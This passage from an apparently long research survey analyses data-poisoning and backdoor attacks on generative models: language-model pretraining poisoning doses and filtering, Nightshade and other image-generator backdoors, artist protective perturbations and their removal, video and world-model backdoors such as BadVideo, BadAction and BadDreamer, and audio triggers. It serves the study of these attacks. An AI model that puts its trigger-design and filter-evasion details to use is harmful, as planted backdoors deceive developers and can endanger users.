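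The form of the poisoned text also mattered a great deal. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if describing how a system works, gave the 92.7% result, while sample conversations in which the assistant obeyed the trigger gave 3.2% in the same test. Prose is also harder to filter out. The number of poisoned documents needed, if measured with one kind of document, may therefore be too high or too low for another.

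Hu and colleagues' attack rarely worked at low doses. They tested lower doses only with their weaker trigger, a rare string of symbols, and did a single training run at each dose. At 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents, that trigger worked on 20.0% of prompts. At 2,500 documents it worked on 1.4%. Those 2,500 documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than the 250 documents that were enough to make a model produce gibberish. The lowest dose did slightly better than one 20 times larger, which the researchers attributed to chance. So for a complex action that has to survive later training, a few thousand documents may give an attacker a backdoor that rarely works. That might still be useful to someone who can try it on thousands of machines. Hu and colleagues also cite Souly and colleagues as showing that poisoning survives fine-tuning and DPO, but that claim does not appear in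 the earlier paper.

Filtering raises the number of documents an attacker has to plant. Graf and colleagues estimated how many comments posted on public web pages would end up in a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. About 72% of simulated comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the Dolma 3 filters for form, language and quality. Together, these rates imply that 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so placing 250 poisoned documents would take attempts on about 190,000 pages. A program that posts comments automatically could manage that. But the comments in this test averaged under 40 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so it isn't clear that 250 short comments would have the same effect. The estimate also assumes an attacker can post on every page that has comments, which overstates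 the attacker's access.

Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish documents but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies. The attack behind the 250-document result is therefore much easier to clean out of the data than false statements in fluent prose.

These findings may not hold for much larger models. The earlier example, with 520 billion parameters and 11 trillion training tokens, is about 40 times Souly and colleagues' largest model on both measures, and their experiments covered only a 22-fold range. In a collection that large, 250 documents would make up about 0.000004% of the text. Many developers also finish pretraining with a phase that gives extra weight to high-quality data, and Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how this phase affects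 poisoning. They expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, but say that confirming this would take larger training budgets than theirs. Developers with such budgets could plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs at several known doses and check which ones still work at the end, as Zhang and colleagues suggest.

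## How do poisoned images change what an image generator produces?

For simple behaviours, a backdoor in a language model seems to need a roughly constant number of poisoned documents. In the best-studied attack on image generators, the poisoned images must instead outweigh the clean images of the subject the attacker wants to corrupt, so a rare subject takes less poison than a common one. Other attacks assume that the attacker controls a large share of the data, or the whole training run.

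### How a generator links words to pictures

Most image generators are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture step by step. During training, the software mixes a picture *x* with random noise *ε*, and the model has to estimate the noise from the mixture. Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, give the standard recipe, which in simplified notation is:

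√*a* · *x* + √(1 − *a*) · *ε*

The number *a* sets the noise level. At *a* = 1 the model's input is only the picture, and at *a* = 0 it is only noise. Training covers the whole range and reduces the squared difference between the estimated noise and the real noise. To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise, removes a little of the noise the model estimates, and repeats. In many generators, including Stable Diffusion, a separate network called an encoder compresses the picture, and the model works on the compressed version.

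The model also receives the caption while it estimates the noise. A text encoder turns the caption into numbers, and cross-attention layers relate each word to regions of the picture. A grey blur is easier to clean up if the caption mentions a dog on a beach, so training rewards the model for using the caption. After many such examples, the word "dog" steers the noise removal towards dogs, or towards cats if enough of the pictures captioned "dog" look like cats to the model.

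### Corrupting one concept

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack designed to do this. The attack has no trigger and affects anyone who uses the targeted word in a prompt. The attacker can add captioned pictures to the training data but has no access to the training process, which is roughly the position of someone who posts pictures online.

An attacker who wants to corrupt "dog" competes only with the clean pictures of dogs and related subjects, so the attack may not take the millions of pictures that many researchers had assumed. They had assumed this because poisoning a classifier can require 20% of its training data, and image generators learn from hundreds of millions of pictures or more. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned pictures, about 0.1% of the captions contain "dog" and 0.049% "dragon". Over 92% of nouns appear in fewer than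 0.04% of the captions, or 240,000 pictures. Shan and colleagues call this concept sparsity and put the usual number of pictures per concept in the thousands. That looks too low for popular words, since even "alien", the rarest of the ten common prompt words they list, would have about 52,000.

The first, crude version of the attack mislabelled pictures, for example by giving pictures of cats captions about dogs. It was tested on 121 concepts: 91 everyday objects and 30 art styles. One generator was trained from scratch on a million pictures, with an average of 2,260 clean pictures related to each concept. Adding 500 mislabelled pictures made 77% of its output for the targeted concept wrong according to an automatic classifier, and 82% according to human raters. With 1,000, the figures were 92% and 98%. However, a standard program that scores how well captions match pictures could find 89%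 of the mislabelled ones, while wrongly flagging 10% of the clean data.

Nightshade hides the mismatch in the pixels, in three steps.

1. The attacker picks captions that centre on the word "dog", so that each example teaches the model mainly about that word.
2. He uses an openly available generator to make typical pictures of cats. Because they resemble one another, they all pull the model in the same direction.
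3. He takes a real photograph of a dog for each caption and changes its pixels slightly, until the generator's encoder gives it nearly the same numbers as one of the cat pictures. A limit on visible change keeps the photograph looking like a dog.

A person who checks the result sees a dog with a correct caption, while the model learns from something close to a cat.

Shan and colleagues tested this on the generator they had trained from scratch and on three pretrained ones, including Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). They counted the attack as successful when the classifier assigned a generated picture to a concept other than the one requested, which happened less than 8% of the time with clean models. Training on about 50 altered pictures produced success rates of 70–80%, and 200 raised them above 84%. Many of the pictures that were still classified correctly were also poor, such as dogs with six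 legs. After training on 50 altered pictures, raters considered only 20% of the correctly classified pictures usable.

#### Is it the count or the rate?

For the generator trained from scratch, the number of altered pictures needed for 90% success grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the concept, averaging 2% of that number. The attack therefore depends on the share of altered pictures for one concept, not in the whole dataset. This needn't conflict with Souly and colleagues' constant count for language models. Their trigger was a phrase that ordinary text was unlikely to contain, so the model learned little about it from the clean data, whereas every clean picture of a dog works against the attack on "dog".

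The most quoted result, that fewer than 100 poisoned pictures can change what SDXL produces for a prompt, comes from an easier test than poisoning its pretraining. Shan and colleagues trained already pretrained models on 100,000 more pictures plus the poison. If 0.1% of those 100,000 show dogs, the update contains only about 100 clean pictures of dogs. Pretraining had used an average of 986,000 pictures related to each concept. 2% of that is nearly 20,000, and the experiments don't test whether the 2% figure holds at that scale. The easier test is still realistic, because updating an existing model is common practice. The effect can also last. A Stable Diffusion model trained on 500 altered pictures still produced the wrong concept 84% of the time after training on another 200,000 clean ones.

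#### Spread to other prompts

The damage spreads to related words, so rewording the prompt doesn't avoid the problem. With 100 altered pictures in SDXL's training data, the attack's success rate averaged 85% for the targeted concept, 76% for the concepts closest in meaning, 22% for more distantly related ones and 5% for unrelated ones. With 300 pictures, the rate for distantly related concepts rose to 55%, while the rate for unrelated ones was 6%. Poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled the images from prompts that named the fantasy painter Michael Whelan without mentioning the genre.

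Attacking many concepts at once can ruin the whole model. Shan and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower when they are more alike. After attacks on 250 concepts, SDXL's FID rose from 15.0 to 39.6. A model that outputs random noise scores 49.4. The attacks used 100 altered pictures per concept, or 25,000 in total, alongside 100,000 clean ones. A fifth of the data was poisoned, far more than one artist could supply.

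The caption-matching program that found 89% of the crude fakes found only 47% of the Nightshade pictures, and removing those reduced the attack's success by less than 4%. Replacing every caption with a machine-written one hardly helped, because the captioning model also described the pictures as dogs. The attacker also did not need to know which generator the victim would train. With 200 pictures made for one model, the attack worked on the others 72% to 90% of the time. The defenses tested were mostly standard tools, though, and Shan and colleagues concede that a matching program adapted to the attack might do better.

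### Triggers in the prompt and in the noise

Nightshade changes the images that every user gets when they put a particular word in a prompt. A backdoor changes the output only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be in the prompt or in the random noise the generator starts from.

*Rickrolling the Artist*, by Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, puts the trigger in the prompt. The attacker retrains only the text encoder, so that one unusual character, such as a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one, makes it encode the attacker's prompt instead of the user's. The rest of the generator is unchanged and draws what the attacker's prompt describes. The attacker has to publish the altered encoder and get people to use it, but a user could then trigger the backdoor by pasting in a prompt copied from elsewhere.

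BadDiffusion, which Chou, Chen and Ho published in 2023, uses the starting noise. It changes the training recipe for the poisoned examples. In place of an ordinary picture they have a target picture *y*, and a fixed pattern *r* enters the mixture as well:

√*a* · *y* + (1 − √*a*) · *r* + √(1 − *a*) · *ε*

As *a* falls to 0, the target picture disappears and only the pattern and the noise remain. The model learns to turn that combination into *y*, but it still produces ordinary pictures from noise without the pattern. VillanDiffusion, by the same three researchers, extends the approach to more kinds of diffusion model and to triggers in captions. A benchmark, BackdoorDM, now compares these attacks.

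Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026) argue in *TEMPO-Diffusion* that noise triggers have little practical value. They accept that these attacks almost always work when the starting noise contains the trigger pattern, but the software normally draws that noise at random on the user's own machine, where the attacker can't insert anything. BadDiffusion also requires the attacker to change the training objective, which makes it model poisoning as much as data poisoning. This objection to noise triggers doesn't apply to triggers in the prompt, because people share prompts.

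### Changing which features go together

*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) describes an attack that changes how often two features occur together while keeping each feature exactly as common as before. The attacker knows the dataset and can replace some of its pictures, but doesn't need to know anything about the model or its training.

Take two yes-or-no features, and write *P*₁₁ for the share of pictures with both, *P*₁₀ for the share with only the first, *P*₀₁ for the share with only the second and *P*₀₀ for the share with neither. The attacker picks a number *ε* (unrelated to the noise above) and changes the shares as follows:

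- *P*₁₁ and *P*₀₀ each rise by *ε*.
- *P*₁₀ and *P*₀₁ each fall by *ε*.

The changes cancel in the first feature's total frequency, *P*₁₁ + *P*₁₀, and likewise in the second's. A negative *ε* makes the two features appear together less often, again without changing either total.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 portraits, in which smiling and wearing glasses are unrelated. (These figures are invented.) With *ε* = 0.1, the counts change like this:

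| | Glasses | No glasses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 200 → 300 | 300 → 200 | 500 |
| Not smiling | 200 → 100 | 300 → 400 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Before the attack, half of the people in the dataset with glasses are smiling, and so are half of those without. Afterwards, 75% of those with glasses are smiling, compared with 33% of those without. The attacker swaps 100 images of smiling people without glasses for images of smiling people with glasses, and 100 images of unsmiling people with glasses for images of unsmiling people without. These 200 swaps change 20% of the dataset.

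Mohus and colleagues measure the link with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that always occur together:

(*P*₁₁ · *P*₀₀ − *P*₁₀ · *P*₀₁) / √(product of the four totals, as shares)

In the example, the coefficient rises from 0 to 0.10 / √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.41. It changes linearly with *ε* because the four totals stay fixed, so an attacker can also calculate the *ε* that would erase a link already in the data.

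Mohus and colleagues tried the attack on photographs of faces and of food, training ten clean and ten poisoned models for each comparison. They used a diffusion model and a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes pictures and another is trained to tell them from real ones. The coefficient for high cheekbones and being male went from −0.135 to 0.440 in the GAN's output, but only from −0.063 to 0.161 in the diffusion model's. The smallest shift was for olive oil and eggs, from −0.143 to −0.117. All of these shifts were statistically significant, and neither feature's own frequency changed significantly in any of the six comparisons.

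The attack's main weakness is the amount of data it needs. The full attack on cheekbones replaced 58% of the training pictures, leaving no men without high cheekbones in the dataset. In a separate test with the GAN, the effect was significant when the attacker controlled 10% of the data, but not at 5%. These amounts are far larger than the few hundred pictures Nightshade needs, as one would expect of an attack that aims to shift the statistics of a whole dataset.

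The attack is also a little less stealthy than Mohus and colleagues suggest. FID changed significantly in three of the four GAN comparisons, twice for the worse and once for the better. They reasonably reply that a victim has no clean model to compare with. But their claim that checking every combination of features is infeasible seems too strong for pairs of labelled features, since 100 features make only 4,950 pairs. It would be harder to tell which links an attacker had added, and the check can't find links between unlabelled features.

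### Poison that passes into a second model

Some developers train other models on generated pictures, especially when real ones are scarce or private. A false link between a diagnosis and a patient's sex, for example, could pass from a generator into a medical classifier. Two further studies tested whether backdoors can spread the same way. In both, the attacker trains and publishes a generator but never touches the victim's own data.

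In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) added a faint pattern to the training pictures of one class, such as aeroplanes, and left the labels correct. The generator then reproduced the pattern whenever someone asked for an aeroplane. If a victim trains a classifier on these generated pictures, it learns to associate the pattern with aeroplanes. The attacker can then add the pattern to a picture of anything else, and the classifier will label it an aeroplane.

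The experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and the classifiers trained on equal numbers of real and generated pictures. The table compares attack success rates for four existing trigger patterns. "Direct" means that the attacker put the pattern into real training pictures. The overall poison rate was 5%, the same as when the generator had learned from a fully poisoned class.

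| Trigger pattern | Direct | Through the generator, whole class poisoned | Through the generator, half the class poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 96.8% | 99.6% | 76.3% |
| LC | 67.3% | 72.2% | 14.1% |
| Narcissus | 98.8% | 63.3% | 58.6% |
| COMBAT | 97.7% | 75.0% | 63.5% |

The generator best preserved SIG, a simple wave of light and dark stripes. It lost some of the finer detail that Narcissus and COMBAT rely on. The victim would have little reason to suspect an attack, because the classifiers scored at least 94.2% on ordinary pictures, slightly higher than the 93.8% for one trained on real data alone.

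Few attackers would train a large generator from scratch, so Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, which took about an hour. Plain fine-tuning with the COMBAT pattern had a success rate of only 2.5%, partly because the encoder's compression and the noise removal smooth away fine detail. With a sturdier pattern and a changed training objective, the rate rose to 46.5%. That rate probably overstates the attack's effectiveness, because the pattern used to test the classifier was two and a half times as strong as the one used in training.

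Aiken and colleagues instead adapted the noise trigger so that it works without the attacker's help. They trained generators to respond to a very small pattern in the noise, and only during part of the noise-removal process. Ordinary random noise then also activates the backdoor at a low rate, so when a victim asks for many pictures of one class, a few contain the attacker's mark, in this case a magenta square. The attack worked best when the trigger acted early or midway through the process. The backdoor rarely appeared when the trigger acted in the last steps, because the picture was mostly settled by then.

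In one version of the attack, the generator sometimes produced a picture of the wrong class with the square in it, and that picture entered the victim's dataset under a false label. On CALISA, a new collection of American and Canadian road signs, this happened for only 2.7% of the pictures in the affected class. At that rate, about 27 of the 40,000 generated pictures would be bad, yet the classifier trained on the full set failed on every test picture with the square. With a faster method of generating the pictures, a similar share were bad (3.9%), but the attack's success rate was 54%, so the share of bad pictures doesn't by itself predict the damage.

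When the poisoned pictures kept their correct labels, the attack was usually weaker, at 64% for these road signs and 28% for a German set. In Aiken and colleagues' results, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures fell by 1 to 5 percentage points, although they write that it fell by about 12%. They chose a bright square so that software could count it, but a person looking through the pictures might well notice it. One existing defence, which tries to reconstruct the noise trigger from the model, recovered a working trigger in most attempts on the road-sign generators but did much worse on CIFAR-10.

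### The same technique in the hands of artists

Artists can use faint pixel changes, called protective perturbations, to stop generators from learning from their work. Similar tools exist for voices and music. *Nightshade* proposes its attack as a tool for copyright owners, and its developers released the attack as a free program that people downloaded 250,000 times in five days.

Most protective tools have the narrower purpose of stopping people from fine-tuning a generator on 10 or 20 pictures by one artist to copy that artist's style. The survey *Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation* (2024) traces the idea to AdvDM, which makes a picture's noise as hard as possible for the model to estimate. Glaze changes the features that represent the artist's style, and Mist combines two objectives. PhotoGuard is meant to stop people from editing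 a picture with a generator. These tools are designed for cases where most of the pictures in the copier's small set are protected. They are poor at corrupting a large model for everyone. When Shan and colleagues tried this with Glaze's method, they needed 800 pictures, about as many as with crude mislabelling.

The argument for these tools is that artists have few other ways to protect their work. A website can ask crawlers to stay away, but compliance is voluntary and outsiders can't check it. Poisoned pictures can damage the models of developers who ignore the request. Shan and colleagues add that the artist also benefits if a developer detects the poison and discards the picture, since this keeps it out of the training data. That is a good response to the objection that poison can be detected, but it doesn't hold if the developer can remove the perturbation and keep the picture.

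Several studies indicate that protective perturbations can be removed from pictures. LightShed, which Foerster and colleagues presented in 2025, trains a network to recognise the perturbation in a picture, reconstruct it and subtract it. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), LightShed works on several types of protection, including Glaze and perturbations like Nightshade's, because they have a more regular structure than the pictures they protect. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that widely available picture-editing models can also remove such perturbations. The title of an earlier paper, *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), states much the same conclusion.

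Styborski and colleagues offer an explanation for why one kind of copying can get around the protection. They studied textual inversion, which teaches a generator a new "word" from a few pictures and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. When a picture has hardly any noise, the model can't identify the noise and minimizes its error by predicting zero, whatever the word. When a picture is almost all noise, the model only has to return its input. Training therefore shapes the new word mostly at low to middling noise levels. Many protective perturbations work by increasing the model's error averaged over all noise levels, so most of their effect falls in the same range.

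Styborski and colleagues found that protected pictures raised the error at low and middling noise levels but not at high ones. A copier who trains mainly at high noise levels therefore avoids much of the protection. They combined this approach with image compression, which wasn't enough on its own, and a focus on the object in the picture. Against six kinds of protection, they report better results than earlier countermeasures.

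Developers can strengthen a protective tool after someone defeats it. According to *GLEAN* (2024), Glaze's developers released version 2.1 after researchers showed that they could remove the tool's changes by adding noise to a picture and then enlarging it with a generator. The developers claimed that the new version resisted such methods better. But an artist has to choose a protection before publishing, and an update doesn't protect copies that someone has already downloaded. A copier can keep them until a better way to remove the protection appears.

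## What new attacks does video make possible?

A video generator works much like an image generator, but its frames have to fit together over time. Most current video generators are diffusion models, and an attacker can backdoor them in the same general way as image generators. Video also gives the attacker three more things to exploit. First, a clip lasts several seconds, so he can spread content over many frames. Second, a short prompt leaves more of a video undecided than of a picture. For example, a prompt for a man loading strawberries into a car doesn't specify the street behind him or how it changes. Third, some newer models take commands from the user while they generate, so a particular series of commands can work as a trigger.

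*WorldRoamBench* (2026), a benchmark for these newer models, distinguishes passive generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, which turn a prompt into a finished clip, from interactive ones such as Genie 3, which respond to the user's actions while generating. Interactive generators are a type of world model, which predicts how a scene will develop from what has happened so far and, often, from an action. Developers of robots and self-driving cars use world models to plan movements and to produce training data.

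### Meaning that forms across frames

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BadVideo*, put a text trigger in the prompt and hide the attacker's content in details that the prompt left open. The video still shows roughly what the user asked for. They tested three kinds of target:

- **Split content:** two halves of an offensive word appear in different frames, and the viewer puts them together.
- **A changing object:** a billboard in the background starts with a political message and turns into an insult.
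- **A changing style:** the look of the scene gradually becomes disturbing, for example when a peaceful place decays into ruins.

Checks that examine one frame at a time can miss a meaning that forms only across frames.

To build a poisoned example, the researchers start from an ordinary caption. A language model rewrites it as two descriptions, one for the beginning of the clip and one for the end, and adds the attacker's content to both. An image generator draws the opening frame and edits it to make the closing one, and a video generator fills in the movement between them. The finished clip goes into the training set with the original caption plus the trigger. Wang and colleagues put the cost of 200 such clips at $6.33 in rented computing time, excluding fine-tuning.

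They fine-tuned two open models, LaVie and Open-Sora 1.2, on 1,000 captioned clips, 200 of them poisoned. They then inserted the trigger at random positions in 1,000 new captions. A multimodal model, which can read images as well as text, checked every frame of each resulting video for the attacker's content. Volunteers did the same for 100 randomly chosen videos. The table also shows how often the multimodal model judged that a video still contained what the prompt described. The last column measures clean performance with the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), the video counterpart of FID; lower is better.

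| Model and target | Success, judged by a model | Success, judged by people | Requested content kept | FVD without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaVie, no poison | 0% | 0% | 78.5% | 327 |
| LaVie, split content | 84.3% | 92.3% | 74.2% | 353 |
| LaVie, changing object | 86.5% | 91.6% | 72.8% | 342 |
| LaVie, changing style | 88.2% | 90.2% | 76.4% | 320 |
| Open-Sora, no poison | 0% | 0% | 89.6% | 311 |
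| Open-Sora, split content | 80.5% | 79.5% | 72.6% | 355 |
| Open-Sora, changing object | 81.6% | 83.3% | 71.0% | 358 |
| Open-Sora, changing style | 96.4% | 93.5% | 74.9% | 312 |

The attack clearly works under these conditions, and the two kinds of judge never differ by more than eight points. It is easier to notice on Open-Sora than on LaVie. On Open-Sora, the share of videos that kept the user's content fell by 15 to 19 points, although Wang and colleagues describe that content as well preserved. Two of the three Open-Sora backdoors also left the model with a slightly worse FVD than the 342 it had before any fine-tuning, which might make a customer suspicious if they compared the returned model with the original.

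The backdoors survived some further training. The attacks' success rate stayed above 80% after up to 100 passes over 100 clean clips, a tenth the size of the original set. With so few clips, the result is only weak evidence that the backdoors would survive long retraining on varied data.

### A series of movements as the trigger

In *BadAction*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) attack the user's control over an interactive video model. They test the research system described in *Astra* (2025), which is unrelated to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The user supplies a starting image and steers a camera through the scene. The model generates the video in chunks, each based on the earlier chunks, the camera movements so far and an optional text prompt.

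The trigger is a fixed series of four camera movements: straight ahead, a left turn, straight ahead and a right turn. Once the user has made them, the world freezes and later commands have no effect. To train the model to do this, Wu and colleagues took real clips that came with a record of the camera's movements. They wrote the trigger into part of the record and froze the video from that point on, but left the later movements in the record.

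Training then minimises a mixed loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + *λ* · poisoned loss

Each part measures the squared difference between the direction in which the model would change a noisy chunk and the correct direction. The correct direction points toward the real continuation of the video in the ordinary part and toward the frozen frame in the poisoned part. The number *λ* sets the weight of the poisoned part relative to the ordinary part, and the attack worked best at *λ* = 3. If each part is an average over its own examples, as the formula suggests, the poisoned examples had three-quarters of the total weight in training, whatever their share of the data.

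The poison rate was already high, at 37.5% of the 100 training clips (37 or 38 clips). Wu and colleagues tested only rates between 30% and 40%, so their results don't show how well the attack would work at the rates of 1% or less that are common in research on language models.

To decide whether a video had frozen, they measured how similar its neighbouring frames were after the trigger, on a scale where identical frames score 1. A video counted as frozen if its average dissimilarity (1 minus the similarity) was 0.27 or less, the lowest average found among 100 ordinary videos. This cut-off still allows a fair amount of change in a supposedly frozen video, so it helps that ten volunteers also judged the videos.

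| Trigger | Success, by frame similarity | Success, judged by people | FVD without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | – | – | 345.7 |
| Movements only | 91.0% | 89.6% | 759.1 |
| Movements and text | 84.7% | 81.2% | 772.4 |
| Movements and image | 82.1% | 83.4% | 1,968.5 |
| Movements, text and image | 80.4% | 73.2% | 2,050.8 |

A combined trigger works only when all its parts are present, so it is harder to set off by accident. Older methods that put a trigger only in the starting image succeeded 26% to 69% of the time by the similarity measure, and a trigger word alone succeeded 30% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that movements are the most vulnerable of the inputs they tested. This conclusion seems fair for this model and goal, but most of the older methods were designed for image classifiers.

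Wu and colleagues' claim that the model keeps its ordinary quality is much weaker. Without the trigger present, the model's FVD more than doubled, from 345.7 to 759.1, and it was near or above 2,000 in versions of the attack whose trigger included an image. They point out that other attacks do as badly, but a user would compare the model with a clean one. Fine-tuning on only 100 clips may itself have caused some of the damage.

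The user also has to enter the trigger, because in this threat model the attacker publishes the altered model and can't interfere with it afterwards. An attacker might circulate a camera path for others to load, much as people copy prompts. A user exploring a street might also go straight, left, straight and right by chance, if the movements don't have to match the trigger very exactly. *WorldMark* (2026) notes that interactive models accept actions in incompatible formats, including captions, camera paths and action functions, so a path made for one model may not work on another. A frozen picture is only a nuisance in a game, but would be more serious in a simulator that a developer uses to test a car or a robot.

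### A driving model that forgets a rider

A backdoor can also change what a model predicts will happen next. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacked VaViM, a world model that predicts the next few frames from a car's front camera. Another system, VaVAM, uses VaViM's internal representation of the future to plan the car's path.

Each training example has four input frames and four that the model has to predict. Shuai and colleagues added an oncoming delivery rider in yellow to the input frames, matching the rider's size, position and lighting to each scene. They left the other four frames unchanged, with no rider, so the model learned to predict that such a rider would vanish. The frames it had to predict looked normal because they were real footage.

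With the rider visible in all four opening frames, the results were as follows.

| Poison rate | Rider missing from the predicted frames | Car plans to keep going | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

VaVAM learned only from clean driving records, so the dangerous plans came from the poisoned world model. Poisoning didn't reduce clean performance. The poisoned models' predicted frames had a somewhat better FID, at about 23 compared with 29.5, and their planned paths were also somewhat more accurate.

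Some details make these percentages less certain. Shuai and colleagues don't state how many triggered cases they tested. The poison rates look slightly understated. At the lower rate, each pass through the data included 853 poisoned examples, which is 2.5% of the training and validation records combined but about 3% of the 28,130 training records alone. At the higher rate, the 1,707 poisoned examples are about 6% of the training records. The experiments checked only the planned path at single moments, without letting the car drive on and react, so they don't measure collisions.

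The backdoor also affected other road users. The poisoned model lost a rider in blue 34.2% of the time and a yellow bicycle 39.9% of the time. Both rates are far below 92.5% but well above the 18.8% at which the clean model lost the yellow rider. A tester who tried many kinds of cyclist might therefore notice a problem without knowing the trigger. The attacker wouldn't need to supply the trigger, as with some triggers for language models, because delivery riders in yellow are common in many cities.

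### Altering what a world model reads

An attacker can also change the images a world model starts from, without tampering with its training. This matters in robotics because developers have begun to use world models to turn a few recorded demonstrations into many artificial ones.

*Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a company that sells recordings of robots at work changes the frames very slightly. The recordings look safe, and a robot trained on them directly would behave safely. But when a developer gives the frames to a world model and asks for a new demonstration, the model generates one in which the robot does something else. In one test, the prompt was to put a toy into a gift box, and the attack was meant to make the robot put in a gun, dynamite or a bomb.

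The attack's success depended heavily on the object, the camera angle and the prompt. With a slightly unfamiliar angle and a vague prompt, it worked every time for the gun but only 5% of the time for a bottle of oil that was supposed to stay off a stove. With a familiar angle and a specific prompt, it never worked for six of the nine objects. But the seller decides how to film the recordings and could choose an unfamiliar angle on purpose. Each percentage comes from only 20 generated videos. Rathbun and colleagues didn't train a robot on these videos, because the world model still produced too many physical impossibilities, such as objects appearing from nowhere.

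Their other attack alters a frame so that the world model's predictions fail unless the robot chooses one particular action. A robot that learns by trial and error inside the world model finds that it can make progress only with this action, and comes to prefer it whenever a certain trigger object is in view. The researchers altered 5% of the starting states in a simple navigation task. The trained agents then strongly favoured the attacker's action when they saw the trigger, and otherwise did as well as agents trained without poison. On a larger world model, the researchers showed only that the quality of the predictions depended on the action, and trained no robot. Both attacks assume that the seller has full access to the developer's world model, which is plausible if the developer uses a public one.

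*BadAction* needs a particular series of movements, but an altered starting image can spoil an interactive world whatever the user does. *BadWorld* (Shen, Cui and Yang, 2026) searches for a faint change to that image that makes the model remove too little noise in the early steps of each chunk. Every chunk builds on the previous ones, so the errors accumulate. The attacker can't know where the user will go, so the method alternates between finding the camera paths on which the change does least harm and adjusting the change to work on those paths too. Scenes lost their structure or stopped following the controls in several models, including the one from *Astra*. Shen and colleagues suggest that people could use the same technique as a protective perturbation, to stop others from turning their photographs into explorable worlds.

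### Would a few uploaded videos be enough?

In *BadVideo* and *BadAction*, the attacker runs the fine-tuning, and in *BadAction* also changes the loss. Such an attacker could be a dishonest contractor or someone who publishes a model for others to download. Neither paper shows that an outsider could backdoor a video generator by uploading a few clips and waiting for a developer to collect them, and no published study seems to have tested this. Shan and colleagues did attack image generators using only pictures added to the training data.

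*BadVideo* comes closer to such a test, because it uses a standard training procedure and alters only the data. A contributor who supplied 200 of a developer's 1,000 clips might get a similar result if the developer trained for as long. But 200 clips would be less than 0.001% of a large pretraining set such as Open-Sora 1.2's, which had more than 30 million samples. The lowest poison rate that Wang and colleagues tried was 5%. A fixed number of clips might still be enough for a rare trigger phrase, as it was for simple backdoors in language models, but nobody appears to have checked this for video.

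Uploaders also have less control over the caption or movement record paired with each video. Wang and colleagues took their clips from a subset of Panda-70M, whose captions were written by AI models. An uploader can't add a trigger phrase to a caption that a model will write later, so he would have to show something in the video that is likely to appear in the caption. The *BadAction* examples would be even harder to plant by uploading videos. They need a record in which the camera keeps moving while the picture stands still, but software that inferred the movements from the video would most likely record that the camera had stopped.

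Models that learn to predict the next frames don't have this safeguard, because the correct answer is part of the same video. Whoever supplies the footage therefore controls both the input and the target output. This makes *BadDreamer* the most realistic of the three backdoors for an attacker who can only add data, though the attacker would still have to get hundreds of edited sequences into one developer's fine-tuning set.

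*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) also limits the attacker to changing data. The attacker alters a small fraction of the recorded outcomes that a robot's world model learns from, which makes the robot plan badly. These models predict compact numerical descriptions of a scene rather than video, and in the main experiments the attacker has full knowledge of the victim's model. To find out whether a few uploads would poison a video generator, researchers would have to repeat Souly and colleagues' fixed-count experiment with video clips.

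## Can speech and music models be poisoned?

Researchers have poisoned many models that take sound as input, but very few that generate speech or music. Most of the evidence comes from recognisers, which turn speech into text or assign it a label such as an emotion. Since 2025, several groups have also backdoored language models that accept spoken input. The most detailed recent experiment on a generator manipulated a database that the system retrieves from, rather than its training data.

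### How sound reaches a model

A digital recording is a waveform, a list of numbers that give the sound's pressure at regular intervals, often 16,000 times a second for speech. Many models learn from a processed version of this list. *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* (Xin, Lyu and Ma, 2023) uses a common method, in which software cuts the waveform into short frames and measures how much energy each frame has at each frequency. These measurements form a spectrogram, which shows the sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other. The software then groups the frequencies roughly as the human ear does, puts the energies on a logarithmic scale and compresses each frame into a few numbers.

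Newer models often use audio tokens. *Hidden in the Noise* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a tokeniser turns the waveform into a sequence of whole numbers, much as text tokens stand for pieces of words. A language model takes these numbers and a written prompt as input. Its vocabulary can include both kinds of token, so it can answer in text or sound.

A trigger works only if it survives this conversion. Xin and colleagues tried an ultrasonic tone at 21 kHz, which people can't hear. It worked 99.8% of the time on a model that identifies foods from the sound of someone eating them, but only 14.6% and 2.5% of the time on two models that recognise spoken commands. Their explanation is that the command recordings have 16,000 samples a second, which can't represent frequencies above 8 kHz, so most of the trigger was lost. (Elsewhere, the paper gives the two collections' sampling rates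 the other way round.)

### Where a trigger can sit

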